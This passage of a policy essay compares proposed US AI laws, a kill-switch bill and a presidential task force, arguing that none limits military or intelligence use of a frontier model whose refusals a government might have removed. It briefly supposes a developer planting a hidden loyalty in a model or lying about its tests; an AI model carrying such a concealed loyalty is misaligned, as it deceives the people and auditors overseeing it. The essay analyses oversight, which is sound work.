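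Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues point out, this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff lists threats to personal privacy among the risks that federal oversight should address. But he argues that profit and competition make companies unreliable, which has little bearing on a government that misuses a model. A model built only for an intelligence agency might never be released, and so might never need approval.

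The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties and is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Department's AI centre could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require a minimum level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that states could pass stronger protections. The secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

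Evaluators inside a company might well notice if it removed a model's refusals for a government customer. But they would work for the executive branch, and the commerce secretary serves the president who gave the order. The liability rules would not help the people under surveillance, because the model would be doing what officials intended. States could not do much either, since the Constitution stops them from regulating federal military operations.

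Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs mentions any limit on military or intelligence use. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking for suggestions, so they could add one. Without such a limit, these proposals would restrict a sole developer more than they would restrict the government that uses its model. A power to block dangerous releases could even help the Pentagon pressure a company that refused its terms, as export controls already could.

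A separate proposal might give a developer more power to refuse. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require companies to keep ways of shutting down their advanced systems, and WLRN notes that this could include cutting off users. A company that ran the model on its own computers could in principle cut off the government too. The Pentagon, which accused Anthropic of having that kind of power, would probably seek an exemption for military systems.

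### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments to new laws. MeriTalk reported that his administration backed AI safety principles that he called "morally binding". The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

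Outside auditors might discover that a company had planted a hidden loyalty in its model or had lied about its tests. They would be less useful against an order from the president, because they would be auditing the developer and might lack the clearances to see how an intelligence agency used the model. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which might carry out such an order. He could refuse to pass it on, but the president could then dismiss him. The reported deadline concerns the safety of the companies' work and sets no rule for military or intelligence use.

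Existing law covers part of this gap. The president must keep the intelligence committees in Congress informed of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. This depends on the executive reporting on itself, and Bush told only a few members about the NSA's programme. Congress demanded more of the atomic programme in 1946, when it gave one joint committee a right to full information about it. A similar committee for a single AI project could question the staff, hold up the budget and write a law against a use that no existing law addressed, though it could not veto a presidential order. It would need its own technical experts and direct access to records of how agencies used the model, because otherwise it would learn only what the project chose to tell it.
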